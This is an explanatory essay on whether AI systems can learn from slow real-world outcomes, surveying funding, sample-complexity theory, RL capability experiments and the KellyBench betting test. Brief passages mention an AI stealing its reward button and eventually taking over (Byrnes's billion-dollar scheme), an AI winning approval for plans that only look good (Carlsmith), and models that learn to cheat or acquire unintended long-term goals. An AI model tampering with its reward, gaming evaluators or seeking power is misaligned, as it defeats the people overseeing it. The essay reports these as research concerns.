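Investors have put a lot of money behind both men's ideas. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to the Fortune article *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It was Europe's largest seed round, a start-up's first major funding. Sovereign AI, a British government investor, also backed the company (Sovereign AI, 2026).

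This is strong evidence that investors will fund reinforcement learning on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they will fund training that has to wait for real-world outcomes. Huang and Lin, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, another of the company's investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will get no pretraining and will discover everything through its own experience, in a world built to teach it. That sounds more like a simulator than a business with customers. Three of the six people whom Silver brought in as "cofounders" had worked with him on AlphaStar, which learned to beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. A simulated world can be reset and copied, so a company that trains its system in one avoids most of the difficulties the sceptics describe.

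Sutton is more committed to the real world. He has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* the two argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system's understanding of it always needs updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* also reports Sutton's prediction that people will one day see language models as a "momentary fixation". If he and Javed are right about simulators, Silver's company will eventually need results from outside one. But building agents that never stop learning is still only an aim for Oak Lab, and it doesn't require waiting a year for a reward, since an agent can learn continuously from what happened in the last second.

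### People who set out to earn a billion dollars

Byrnes has a much broader answer to the argument, made in an essay about automating safety research, that training on very long-run rewards takes a lot of waiting and that examples are scarce. He objected that the same argument would "prove" that no human could decide to earn a billion dollars and succeed. People have done it without practising on thousands of earlier billion-dollar companies, and people went to the moon without training on moon landings.

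Byrnes gives an example of how a developer might use an AI that could learn and plan like this. The developer gives the AI an account holding $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if $1 billion can later be withdrawn from it. After the withdrawal, the developer waits another year while lawyers and accountants look for crimes and other misconduct, and only then presses the button. The developer doesn't need to understand the AI's strategy or judge any step of it. Byrnes assumes that the AI wants the button pressed and can't steal it, and admits that the second assumption is rather implausible for a system able to make a billion dollars alone. He isn't recommending the scheme, which he thinks could automate the economy and make trillions of dollars until the AI took over.

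The example shows that a learner can pursue a distant result without having learned how from many earlier results of the same kind, a distinction the argument from cost misses. Byrnes thinks people can do this because a plan can be attractive long before it succeeds. The idea of going to the candy store, for instance, feels good because it includes eating candy, which has often come just before a reward in the past. On this account, a person could learn from thousands of small experiences to want money and admiration, and then work for twenty years towards something they had never experienced.

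The sceptics' calculations apply to particular ways of learning. Barak and Edelman's formula assumes that the learner has to reach the final reward by luck, and Patel's estimate of sample efficiency describes today's models. If a better algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, a developer might need only a few long attempts, or could give the system a long-term goal without training it on long attempts first.

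The strongest reply is that people don't start from nothing. In a separate discussion with Byrnes, a commenter argued that evolution did most of the learning. The commenter imagined a world in which any mistake kills the learner, and said people can survive in places somewhat like that because they inherit strategies from evolution and their culture, and learn only a little themselves. If so, the founder's twenty years depend on what was learned over an enormous number of earlier lives, and a developer would have to pay for something equivalent.

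Byrnes agrees that evolution matters, but he thinks most of what people inherit is a set of drives and a powerful way of learning. For example, people inherit a fear of heights and then learn flexible ways of keeping away from cliffs. A few behaviours, such as vomiting, are fixed reflexes. He also thinks people copy their culture because they want to, so copying is partly a product of reinforcement learning. Evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for founding companies or flying to the moon, since people do these things with the same brains they had thousands of years ago.

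That is a good answer to the claim that evolution supplied the strategies. It is a weaker answer about cost, because a powerful way of learning may itself be the product of evolution's long search. Byrnes describes the kind of AI he has in mind as "yet-to-be-invented", so a developer can't buy it today. Founders also learn from reading about other people's failures, and most people who set out to make a billion dollars never do. Byrnes's example shows that a brain can do this, but not how soon or how cheaply an AI developer could build something similar.

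### What real results have to be worth

Waiting for real-world results still has drawbacks. Scale AI, which sells training data and supports Silver and Sutton's vision, says on its *Era of Experience* page that real-world signals can be "infrequent, delayed, or difficult to interpret", which makes them hard for current training methods to use. A developer that trains on year-old results is also training on the actions of a model it may already have replaced.

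Developers could also base the reward on a prediction of the result, instead of the real result or an expert's opinion. In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman discusses an agent whose reward depends on the predicted long-term consequences of its actions. He calls it a possible middle ground between short-term and long-term agents, though he thinks it is closer to a long-term one. Such an agent could get its reward immediately, and if the predictions were good, it would do nearly as well as one trained on the real consequences.

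So a developer would choose one-year results over first-hour scores only if it expected them to improve the model more than a year of cheaper training would. Real results plainly contain information that expert judgement misses, but that alone doesn't make the case for real-world outcome training. Christiano's route is the exception, because the developer trains on quick scores anyway and gets the late results as a by-product of finding its own mistakes.

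## Whether training on short tasks is enough

A third view is that developers don't need to train on real-world outcomes, which can take a year to arrive, because pretraining and a great many checkable tasks that take minutes will produce systems that can also handle long tasks.

### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel attributes this view to the AI companies. He describes their current research as a bet that training on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will produce general problem-solving skills, including the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. A model with such skills could run a business without having trained on a business's profits.

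People who favour the bet reply to Patel's complaint about sample efficiency that wasteful training matters little, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care more about how quickly a model learns within a session, which has improved as developers have done more reinforcement learning. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. If a model could hold six months of work in its context window (the text it can take into account at once), it might learn a job without any change to its weights.

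Patel says it is an open empirical question whether the bet will succeed, even if companies raise their spending on training environments from billions of dollars to a trillion. His standard for success is high. The model would have to give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race in Texas than Johnson could give himself, and it would have to build SpaceX if given $100 million in 2002. But a model could fall far short of this standard and still make training on yearly profits a poor investment, because most companies would be content with one that ran an ordinary business as well as its current managers do.

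### Short-term thinking about long-term questions

Christiano gives a more specific reason to expect skills to carry over. He thinks most planning is short-horizon thinking applied to long-horizon questions. For example, an owner deciding whether to open a second shop might spend an afternoon comparing rents and estimating demand. The consequences last for years, but a model could practise that afternoon's work on short tasks. Pretraining also helps, because a model trained only to predict the next word still learns a lot about how events unfold over years.

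Christiano is less sure about some other mental work, such as forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, which may effectively take much longer. But a system can pursue a distant goal without being superhuman at any of these skills. He therefore expects that developers could quickly fine-tune a capable model (give it a short extra round of training) to pursue long-term goals, and thinks a model might also come to pursue them without anyone intending it.

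A short-term system can also serve somebody else's long-term goal. In an example from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and asks an AI what to do. Carlsmith's AI cares only about the immediate reward for each step it suggests, whereas the AI in Byrnes's version was rewarded after the money arrived. If the person can recognise a good step, even one they couldn't have thought of, the AI does best by suggesting steps that lead to a billion dollars.

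This method is only as good as the person's judgement. Carlsmith notes that if the AI can win approval for plans that don't work, the person will get plans that merely look good. Silver and Sutton's complaint about expert judgement also applies, because the AI would never earn reward for a good step that the person underrated. The method works best when good plans are hard to think of but easy to check, and much of business strategy is hard to check.

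If Christiano is right, the cost of real-world outcome training offers little protection against the dangers Cohen describes, because a developer could get the abilities from short tasks and add a long-term goal at the end, without running a year-long episode. Carlsmith also worries that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. He expects people to want long-term systems because they care about things like a company's profit over the next year. He adds that developers already use short training to influence how models treat distant effects. For example, they can use brief conversations to teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that nobody will set off for a decade.

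However, skills and goals might not transfer equally well. A model could become good at year-long projects without having any goals that lie a year away. Shah, for instance, doubts that a model that learned to cheat on week-long tasks would by default come to seek power. Experiments on short and long tasks have mostly measured skills, so they bear only on the half of Christiano's argument that concerns skills.

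### Why training needs some successes to start with

The bet depends on pretraining because reinforcement learning can't start from nothing. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set of attempts a zero-advantage group, and points out that these groups tend to occur on the problems where a model most needs to learn something new.

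If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. At a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups contain a success. At one in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 does, so the developer has to run about 100,000 attempts to get one useful comparison. Pretraining, and any imitation of worked examples that follows it, has to make successes common enough for reinforcement learning to work.

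A model that can do each part of a task can't necessarily do the whole task. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, showed this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Qu trained three small language models until they could perform either operation almost perfectly, then tested them on problems that required two to four operations in sequence, including at least one of each kind. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then trained the models for 150 reinforcement learning updates, rewarding them only for getting the whole sequence right.

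Two of the three models learned nothing, but their results changed completely if they were first given a few worked examples of mixed sequences, as the figures for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, show.

| Practice before reinforcement learning | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

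The third model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from 0% to 47.6% without any mixed examples. Qu found in its records that it had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. So very rare successes can be enough for a model to improve, and a test on other problems may miss them. These are toy tasks and tiny models, but developers rely on the same mechanism for large models.

A model that writes good advertisements and reads accounts well might never combine those skills to build a successful company. If the score only recorded whether the company survived for five years, every failure would get the same score. Profit is a better signal because a company that lost £10,000 scores higher than one that lost £50,000, and training can use the difference. The problem is worst for all-or-nothing results, such as winning a court case or an election.

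### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from, so it may only make a model's existing successes more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether a model can find the answer within 256 tries. The paper compared base models, before reinforcement learning, with the trained versions on maths, programming and problems involving images.

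The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but they no longer found some solutions that the base models found only rarely.

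Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level maths problems, the base model had a valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing. The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

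Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. They suggested that reinforcement learning might do more if developers ran it on a larger scale or let models interact with an environment over many turns. Their tests mostly used problems with a single final answer.

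Some researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning only needs more time. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training on a wide range of tasks improved a model with 1.5 billion weights by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The large gain on logic puzzles suggests that a model can improve greatly on tasks it was initially poor at. But gains in accuracy alone can't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' models gained accuracy too. The model in *Scaling Up RL* had also been distilled before this training, so it had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

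*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that short training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, while long training can modestly improve its reasoning. It examines 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a separate test, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after progress had seemed to stop.

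*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the order of training matters. When researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school-level maths. When the same model was first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. This is evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But 32 attempts may be too few to show the reversal that Yue and colleagues found, which sometimes appeared only after hundreds.

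Cai and colleagues tested five models on three sets of maths problems, with up to 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of the method's three rounds, they found the limit of what the model could solve, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond that limit, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions were new information from outside the model, so the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. It suggests that a small amount of imitation can give reinforcement learning something to build on, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found the new solutions by itself.

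*Tasks with several steps.* Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model that could search for information. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 200 problems, then gave each version up to 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

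On 100 of these two-stage questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81. Zhai and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities when a task requires several dependent steps. But the trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 maths problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

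Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third version, trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 problems, solved only 73 of the two-stage questions. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained version couldn't, and failed on only one that the imitation-trained version solved. So for this kind of task, reinforcement learning seems to have worked better than imitation, even though Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

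None of this work settles the dispute for the largest models. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls it "fundamental and unresolved", and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes it as an ongoing debate several months later. Qu argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. The 2026 experiments mostly support this, and they make it unlikely that reinforcement learning on short tasks creates abilities from nothing.

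The dispute matters less for long tasks than it may seem. Under Barak and Edelman's formula, a model with a 2% risk of a fatal mistake at each step would almost certainly fail a 500-step task even with 256 tries. If practice on short tasks cut the risk to 0.1% per step, the model would succeed on about 61% of tries. It could already do each step, but anyone testing the whole task would see a new ability. Greater reliability could therefore make models much better at long tasks, provided that those tasks consist of steps the model can practise separately.

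### Longer versions of familiar tasks

Patel takes a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a hint that reinforcement learning on short tasks doesn't necessarily produce good performance on long ones. Patel had asked him about models doing worse when given a lot of text. Amodei said that if a company trains a model at a short context length but offers it to users at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations".

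The remark proves very little, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei said "maybe", and he was talking about the amount of text, which is different from the length of a project. A model can read a million words in one short task, or manage a shop for a year from a one-page summary it updates every night.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested the effect of length directly by training a model only on short versions of six kinds of task involving large amounts of text, then testing it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model was trained to find two items in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, then tested on eight items in texts of 2 to 4 million tokens.

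The results depended on the harness, the software that controls what text a model sees and what tools it can use. Without one, the model improved on short tasks but much less on long ones, as Amodei's remark would suggest. Zhang and colleagues got the best results from a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long text in a separate store. The model writes small programs that cut the text into pieces and send each piece to a fresh copy of the model. With this harness, training on short tasks raised scores on both short and long ones.

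To count the messages of a certain type in a file, the model can learn to divide the file into short sections, have copies of itself label the messages in each, and add up the results. A file eight times as long needs more sections, but each copy still sees a short piece of text of a familiar kind. Other harnesses worked well on tasks that an ordinary program could solve, but did worse when every piece needed judgement. One had learned to read fixed portions of the text, which worked at the training length but failed on longer texts.

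The same harness also helped skills transfer between subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to match documents by writing style and tested it on matching maths problems. They trained another to identify opinions in tweets and tested it on finding errors in records of language models' work. In both cases the model could reuse its general method and leave the unfamiliar details to the copies. They also trained a model on easy, artificial tasks with simulated tools, and its performance on eight difficult sets of tasks rose by 26.9% on average.

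This is good evidence for the laboratories' bet and for Christiano's account of planning, because the training never included the long tasks. It also weakens Patel's inference from Amodei's remark, since a developer can avoid some of the difficulty of long tasks by changing the software around the model. But the long tasks were longer only in that they contained more text. The text stayed the same whatever the model did, and the model could handle most pieces without knowing what was in the others. A shop that raises its prices in March changes which customers it has in June, so nobody can split its year into months and solve each one alone.

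Developers can also lengthen the training tasks gradually. *h1* (2025) describes a method that joins existing short problems into chains, first short and then longer, and scores only the final result. If a model solves each problem half the time, it will complete a chain of ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter chains raises its success on each problem to 90%, it will complete the chain of ten about a third of the time, which is often enough to start training on chains of that length. The paper reports gains over the base model even when the base model gets very many attempts, and some transfer to much harder tasks.

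People can only guess whether this could continue up to projects lasting months. In one online discussion, a participant expected developers to double both the number of training problems and their average length every six months. Another predicted that this would stop working beyond a certain length, because the model would need ways of thinking that it would essentially never produce by chance. *h1* is evidence against the strongest version of that objection, but it uses chains of problems with known answers, which take almost no effort to lengthen. Developers can't create the task of running a business for five years by joining 60 one-month tasks with known answers.

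### A season of betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests how leading models handle open-ended work when nobody has divided the task for them. It gives them a sum of money and asks them to make it grow by betting on the full 2023-24 English Premier League season, replayed one matchday at a time with real bookmakers' odds. Before each of the 120 matchdays, a model can study past results and player statistics, write its own forecasting programs and decide how much to bet. Afterwards it sees the results and can change its approach.

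The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the size of a bet. If a bet wins $r$ pounds for each pound staked, and the bettor thinks it will win with probability $p$, the rule is to stake a fraction $f = (rp - (1-p))/r$ of the money available. At even odds, someone who believes a team has a 55% chance of winning should stake 10%. If the true chance is 48%, a bettor who repeats this mistake 120 times will typically lose about two thirds of the money. To succeed, a bettor therefore needs both good forecasts and a realistic idea of how wrong they might be.

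Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and some models lost everything in some runs. Only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit. Because a single season's profit depends partly on luck, Grady and colleagues also wrote a 52-point scale for the quality of a strategy, with help from people with experience at betting funds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5%. Giving it research papers on betting, or a different harness, didn't make it profitable.

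Most people who bet against bookmakers lose money too. The odds included a margin of about 5.3% in the bookmakers' favour, and the models had only data that the market could already have taken into account. So their failure to profit isn't strong evidence that the models lack an ordinary human skill. But the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny. A model that started with £220 and bet a penny on every matchday could have lost at most £1.20, which would have put it well ahead of the best average result. Instead, the models kept staking large sums without an advantage over the market, and Grady and colleagues found that they adapted poorly when their strategies failed.

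The test doesn't show whether training on short tasks caused these failures, because Grady and colleagues couldn't control how the companies had trained the models. It also used models from early 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. A developer could also train on this task without waiting for new matches, because the test includes three earlier seasons for training and scores the agent after every matchday. Past seasons can be used this way because the agent's bets don't affect the matches, whereas a company's decisions affect its customers and rivals.

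Overall, training on short tasks transfers best when a longer task repeats work that the model already does well, such as processing more text with the same method or following a chain of searches. KellyBench instead requires a model to judge from slow, noisy results whether its strategy is working, and to abandon it if it isn't. Running a business requires this all the time, and none of these experiments shows that models can learn it from short tasks. The experiments also didn't involve fine-tuning a model to pursue a long-term goal, so they don't test Christiano's expectation that this would be quick.

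## How the cost of learning grows with the length of an attempt

If a model can't learn to run a business from short tasks, a developer may have to train it on long attempts instead. Sceptics say this would cost too much. Training takes episodes, computation and calendar time, and longer attempts affect each of these differently. The model needs some number of episodes before it performs well. Each episode uses computation, which depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. The developer also has to wait for results, often many times over, because each update to the weights changes the model that makes the next attempts. For example, a model can set an annual subscription price with almost no computation, but the developer has to wait a year for the result.

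### Whether longer tasks need more episodes

Barak and Edelman's exponential formula describes a learner that relies on luck, but theorists have also asked how well the best possible learner could do. Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that researchers regard long tasks as very hard, yet the best mathematical guarantees barely depended on length. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove that longer tasks need more episodes without those assumptions.

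The question concerns problems small enough to list every situation, called a state, and every action. For example, a shop might have three stock levels and either weak or strong demand, which makes six states, and a choice of three prices. The current state and price determine the probability of each possible state the next day. These probabilities are fixed, but the learner doesn't know them. An episode lasts $H$ days, and the learner has to find a policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

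To make the comparison fair, theorists scale the total reward for an episode to lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, if the shop could earn one point a day, coming within a tenth of a point of the best policy would be far harder over 1,000 days than over ten. Much of the earlier work had also capped each day's reward at $1/H$, which excludes any task with one big payoff at the end. Jiang and Agarwal wanted to drop that cap, and conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then grow in proportion to $H$.

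Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows only with powers of $\log H$. Lengthening the episode from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies their bound on that number by less than eight.

This works because a longer episode also supplies more data. Over 1,000 days, the toy shop can pass through its 18 combinations of state and price many times, and the learner records what follows each time. It can then estimate how an untried policy would perform by joining recorded days together, without running another episode. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues starts from a finite list of policies that must include a nearly optimal one, and runs new episodes only when its records contain too little data about the states that a policy would visit.

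Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithm, so the number of episodes needn't grow with length. But their bound has the number of states in an exponent. With ten states and two actions, it is at least $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion episodes, if the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with length, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of the number of episodes needed.

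Both results also count only episodes. Each episode still has $H$ steps, so computation and waiting time still grow with $H$. The algorithm from 2020 also has to simulate every policy on its list, which grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### When the score arrives only at the end

The learner in these theorems sees its reward after every step. An owner who was told only a company's total five-year profit would have much less information. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that get one score per episode, and gives an algorithm that needs at most on the order of $C H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

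- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.
- $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one, with total scores again between 0 and 1.
- $C$, the coverability coefficient, measures how much the situations that different policies reach can differ. Suppose someone fixes a mixture of situations and actions for each step. $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy visits some combination more often than the mixture contains it, for the best choice of mixture.

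The coefficient comes from *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It equals 1 if every policy leads to the same places and is large if policies lead to very different ones. The full bound also includes a factor for how complex the learner's possible reward and value functions are, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples this bound. Increasing the length from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000 if $C$ stays the same. This is much faster growth than a logarithm, but the bound is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a better algorithm might need fewer episodes. One factor of $H$ arises because the algorithm runs $H$ separate episodes in each round. It follows its current policy for one step in the first episode, two steps in the second, and so on, before switching to a fixed reference policy.

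Chen and colleagues find that this bound is larger by a factor of about $H$ than a similar one for learners that observe the reward at every step. They call the two kinds of feedback "almost" equivalent statistically, which is reasonable in a field concerned with exponential growth. But a factor of 100 would matter to a developer paying for year-long attempts.

They also found a case in which end-only feedback is exponentially worse than feedback after each step. The tasks have just two steps, and the learner already knows how actions lead to situations. Only the reward is unknown, and it depends on $d$ hidden numbers through a fairly simple formula. With a reward after each step, existing algorithms need around $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With only the total reward, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best score needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.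 This is consistent with their main bound, which is useful only when $C$ is modest. The tasks are easy with per-step rewards because of the simple formula, which doesn't require $C$ to be modest.

Late feedback can therefore be hard to learn from even when an attempt involves only two decisions, if the total doesn't show what each contributed. For the same reason, a business owner who sees monthly accounts can learn much more easily than one who sees a single figure after five years, even if both care only about the five-year total.

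Most of the assumptions behind these theorems fail for language models. A model's state is all the text it has seen so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so the same state rarely recurs and the model can't build up records as the toy shop does. Real customers and rivals also change, while the toy shop's rules are fixed. Chen and colleagues allow for unlimited states, but their learner must start with a set of candidate functions that includes one very close to the truth. Their general algorithm also involves an optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient.

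The bounds are also pessimistic because they cover a learner that starts with almost no information and might face the worst possible task. A pretrained model already has a good deal of information about shops, so it could need far fewer episodes than any of these bounds suggest. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many episodes a developer would need, but they do rule out the general claim that longer tasks must require many more episodes.

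### Changing the horizon and nothing else

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measured the effect of a longer horizon in an artificial task. A small network labelled handwritten digits and got a reward of 1 for each correct label. The digits were independent, so no label affected what came next. The experiment varied the horizon, which is how far back the training procedure spread the credit for each reward. With a horizon of 1, only the label that earned the reward got credit. With longer horizons, up to 256, many earlier labels also got some credit, though they had not affected the reward.

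This misplaced credit adds noise to each update. The theory predicts that the noise has a fixed part, which comes from the task, and a part that grows in proportion to the horizon. The number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should then follow $a + bh$, where $h$ is the horizon and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the accuracy. The measured number of samples needed to reduce the error rate to 1% followed this line closely, except at short horizons and for larger models.

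If $a$ were, say, a million samples and $b$ were 1,000, a horizon of 256 would take only 25% more samples than a horizon of 1. At a horizon of 100,000, the fixed part would hardly matter, and doubling the horizon would nearly double the number of samples.

This refines an assumption in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the world. According to Hilton and colleagues, Cotra assumed that the amount of training data needed grows in proportion to an "effective horizon length", which also accounts for sparse and noisy rewards. Under strict proportionality, increasing the effective horizon from one minute to one year multiplies the data by 525,600. The increase would be much smaller if a large part of the data requirement were fixed regardless of horizon, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether that part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. Cotra's assumption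 is also partly a matter of definition, since effective horizon is defined as whatever scales with the data. We would still need to know how the effective horizon of a real business compares with the length of its financial year.

The experiment fits better with Wang and colleagues' theorem than it first appears, because Hilton and colleagues counted individual steps rather than episodes. Doubling an episode's length doubles its steps, so the number of episodes needed could stay about the same if each step produces a reward. This no longer holds if the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

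If the noise doubles, doubling the number of samples in each update cancels out the increase. A developer could collect the extra samples in parallel, so a longer horizon would require more attempts but no more rounds of waiting.

But the digit task leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The network never has to discover a good sequence of actions, and an early mistake has no later effect. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the digit result to support training agents on longer interactions only as they become more competent. That may well be good practice, but a task with independent steps can't show that it is. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the earlier studies, including the digit study, didn't check how well their fitted laws predict new results.

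### Reusing old attempts

A developer who could learn more from each attempt would need fewer of them. The methods that now dominate language-model training learn little from each attempt because they are "on-policy", meaning they need fresh attempts by the current model and can reuse old ones only a little. This works when attempts are quick and easy to run, but Seohong Park, a researcher at Berkeley, notes in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that a real robot, with a person standing by to reset it, would need more than several months to produce as many samples as this kind of training uses.

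Off-policy methods can learn from any record, regardless of who made it or when. The most common is Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. It can update an estimate before the episode ends, by moving it towards the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate for the next step. A company could apply this to years of old records, so it looks ideal for learning from slow real-world results.

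But tomorrow's estimate is also partly wrong, and its error carries over into today's estimate. If each link in the chain adds an error of 0.1% of the full score, always in the same direction, the error after 1,000 links is as large as the full score. Park's essay puts the practical limit at roughly 100 meaningful decisions, but this is a rough judgement, and the experiments don't locate an exact threshold.

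*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions is correct and moves the agent forward, while the other sends it back to the start. The agent has to learn the whole sequence, which ranged from 256 to 4,096 positions. The training data covered every position evenly, so the agent never had to find the correct actions by luck. The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 steps of actual rewards before using its own estimate of the rewards that follow.

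The ordinary version got worse much faster as the lock grew longer. Each of its estimates agreed well with the next, but they were far from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. A bigger network or slower learning helped little. The 64-step version did much better because its chain of estimates had far fewer links, 64 instead of 4,096 for the longest lock.

The team then trained simulated robots to move blocks, solve a button puzzle and steer a humanoid through a maze. They used up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of four standard methods could solve all four tasks, and all failed completely at a task with eight blocks. Enlarging the network to 591 million weights wasn't enough either.

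Park and colleagues found that only shortening the horizon helped consistently. They did this by using several steps of real rewards, as with the lock, or by splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the movements to reach it. A method that shortened both the chain of estimates and the policy's task was the only one to make real progress on all four problems, but it still didn't master them all. The essay describes such techniques as reducing the problem by a constant factor. A 64-step link turns 6,400 decisions into 100, but it turns 64,000 into 1,000, so the difficulty returns as tasks get longer.

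These experiments are good evidence about Q-learning because the researchers ruled out many other explanations for its failure. Developers mostly train language models with on-policy methods, which are much less affected by accumulating errors, so the experiments don't show that language models stop learning after 100 decisions. But when real-world results are slow, on-policy methods need new attempts that take months, and Q-learning, the best-known way of learning from old attempts, gets worse as tasks get longer.

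### How much a single result can teach

Another argument starts from how little a pass or a fail can tell a model. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a 50% success rate that is 1 bit, the maximum. At 1% it is 0.08 bits, since the model nearly always fails and another failure is hardly news.

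Dwarkesh Patel compares learning from outcomes with imitation. A model that gave the right answer a probability $p$ of 1% gains $-\log_2 p$, or 6.6 bits, from seeing that answer. This is about 80 times as much as it gains on average from a pass-or-fail reward for its own attempt.

| Success rate | Most a pass or fail can teach, on average | What seeing the right answer teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
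| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

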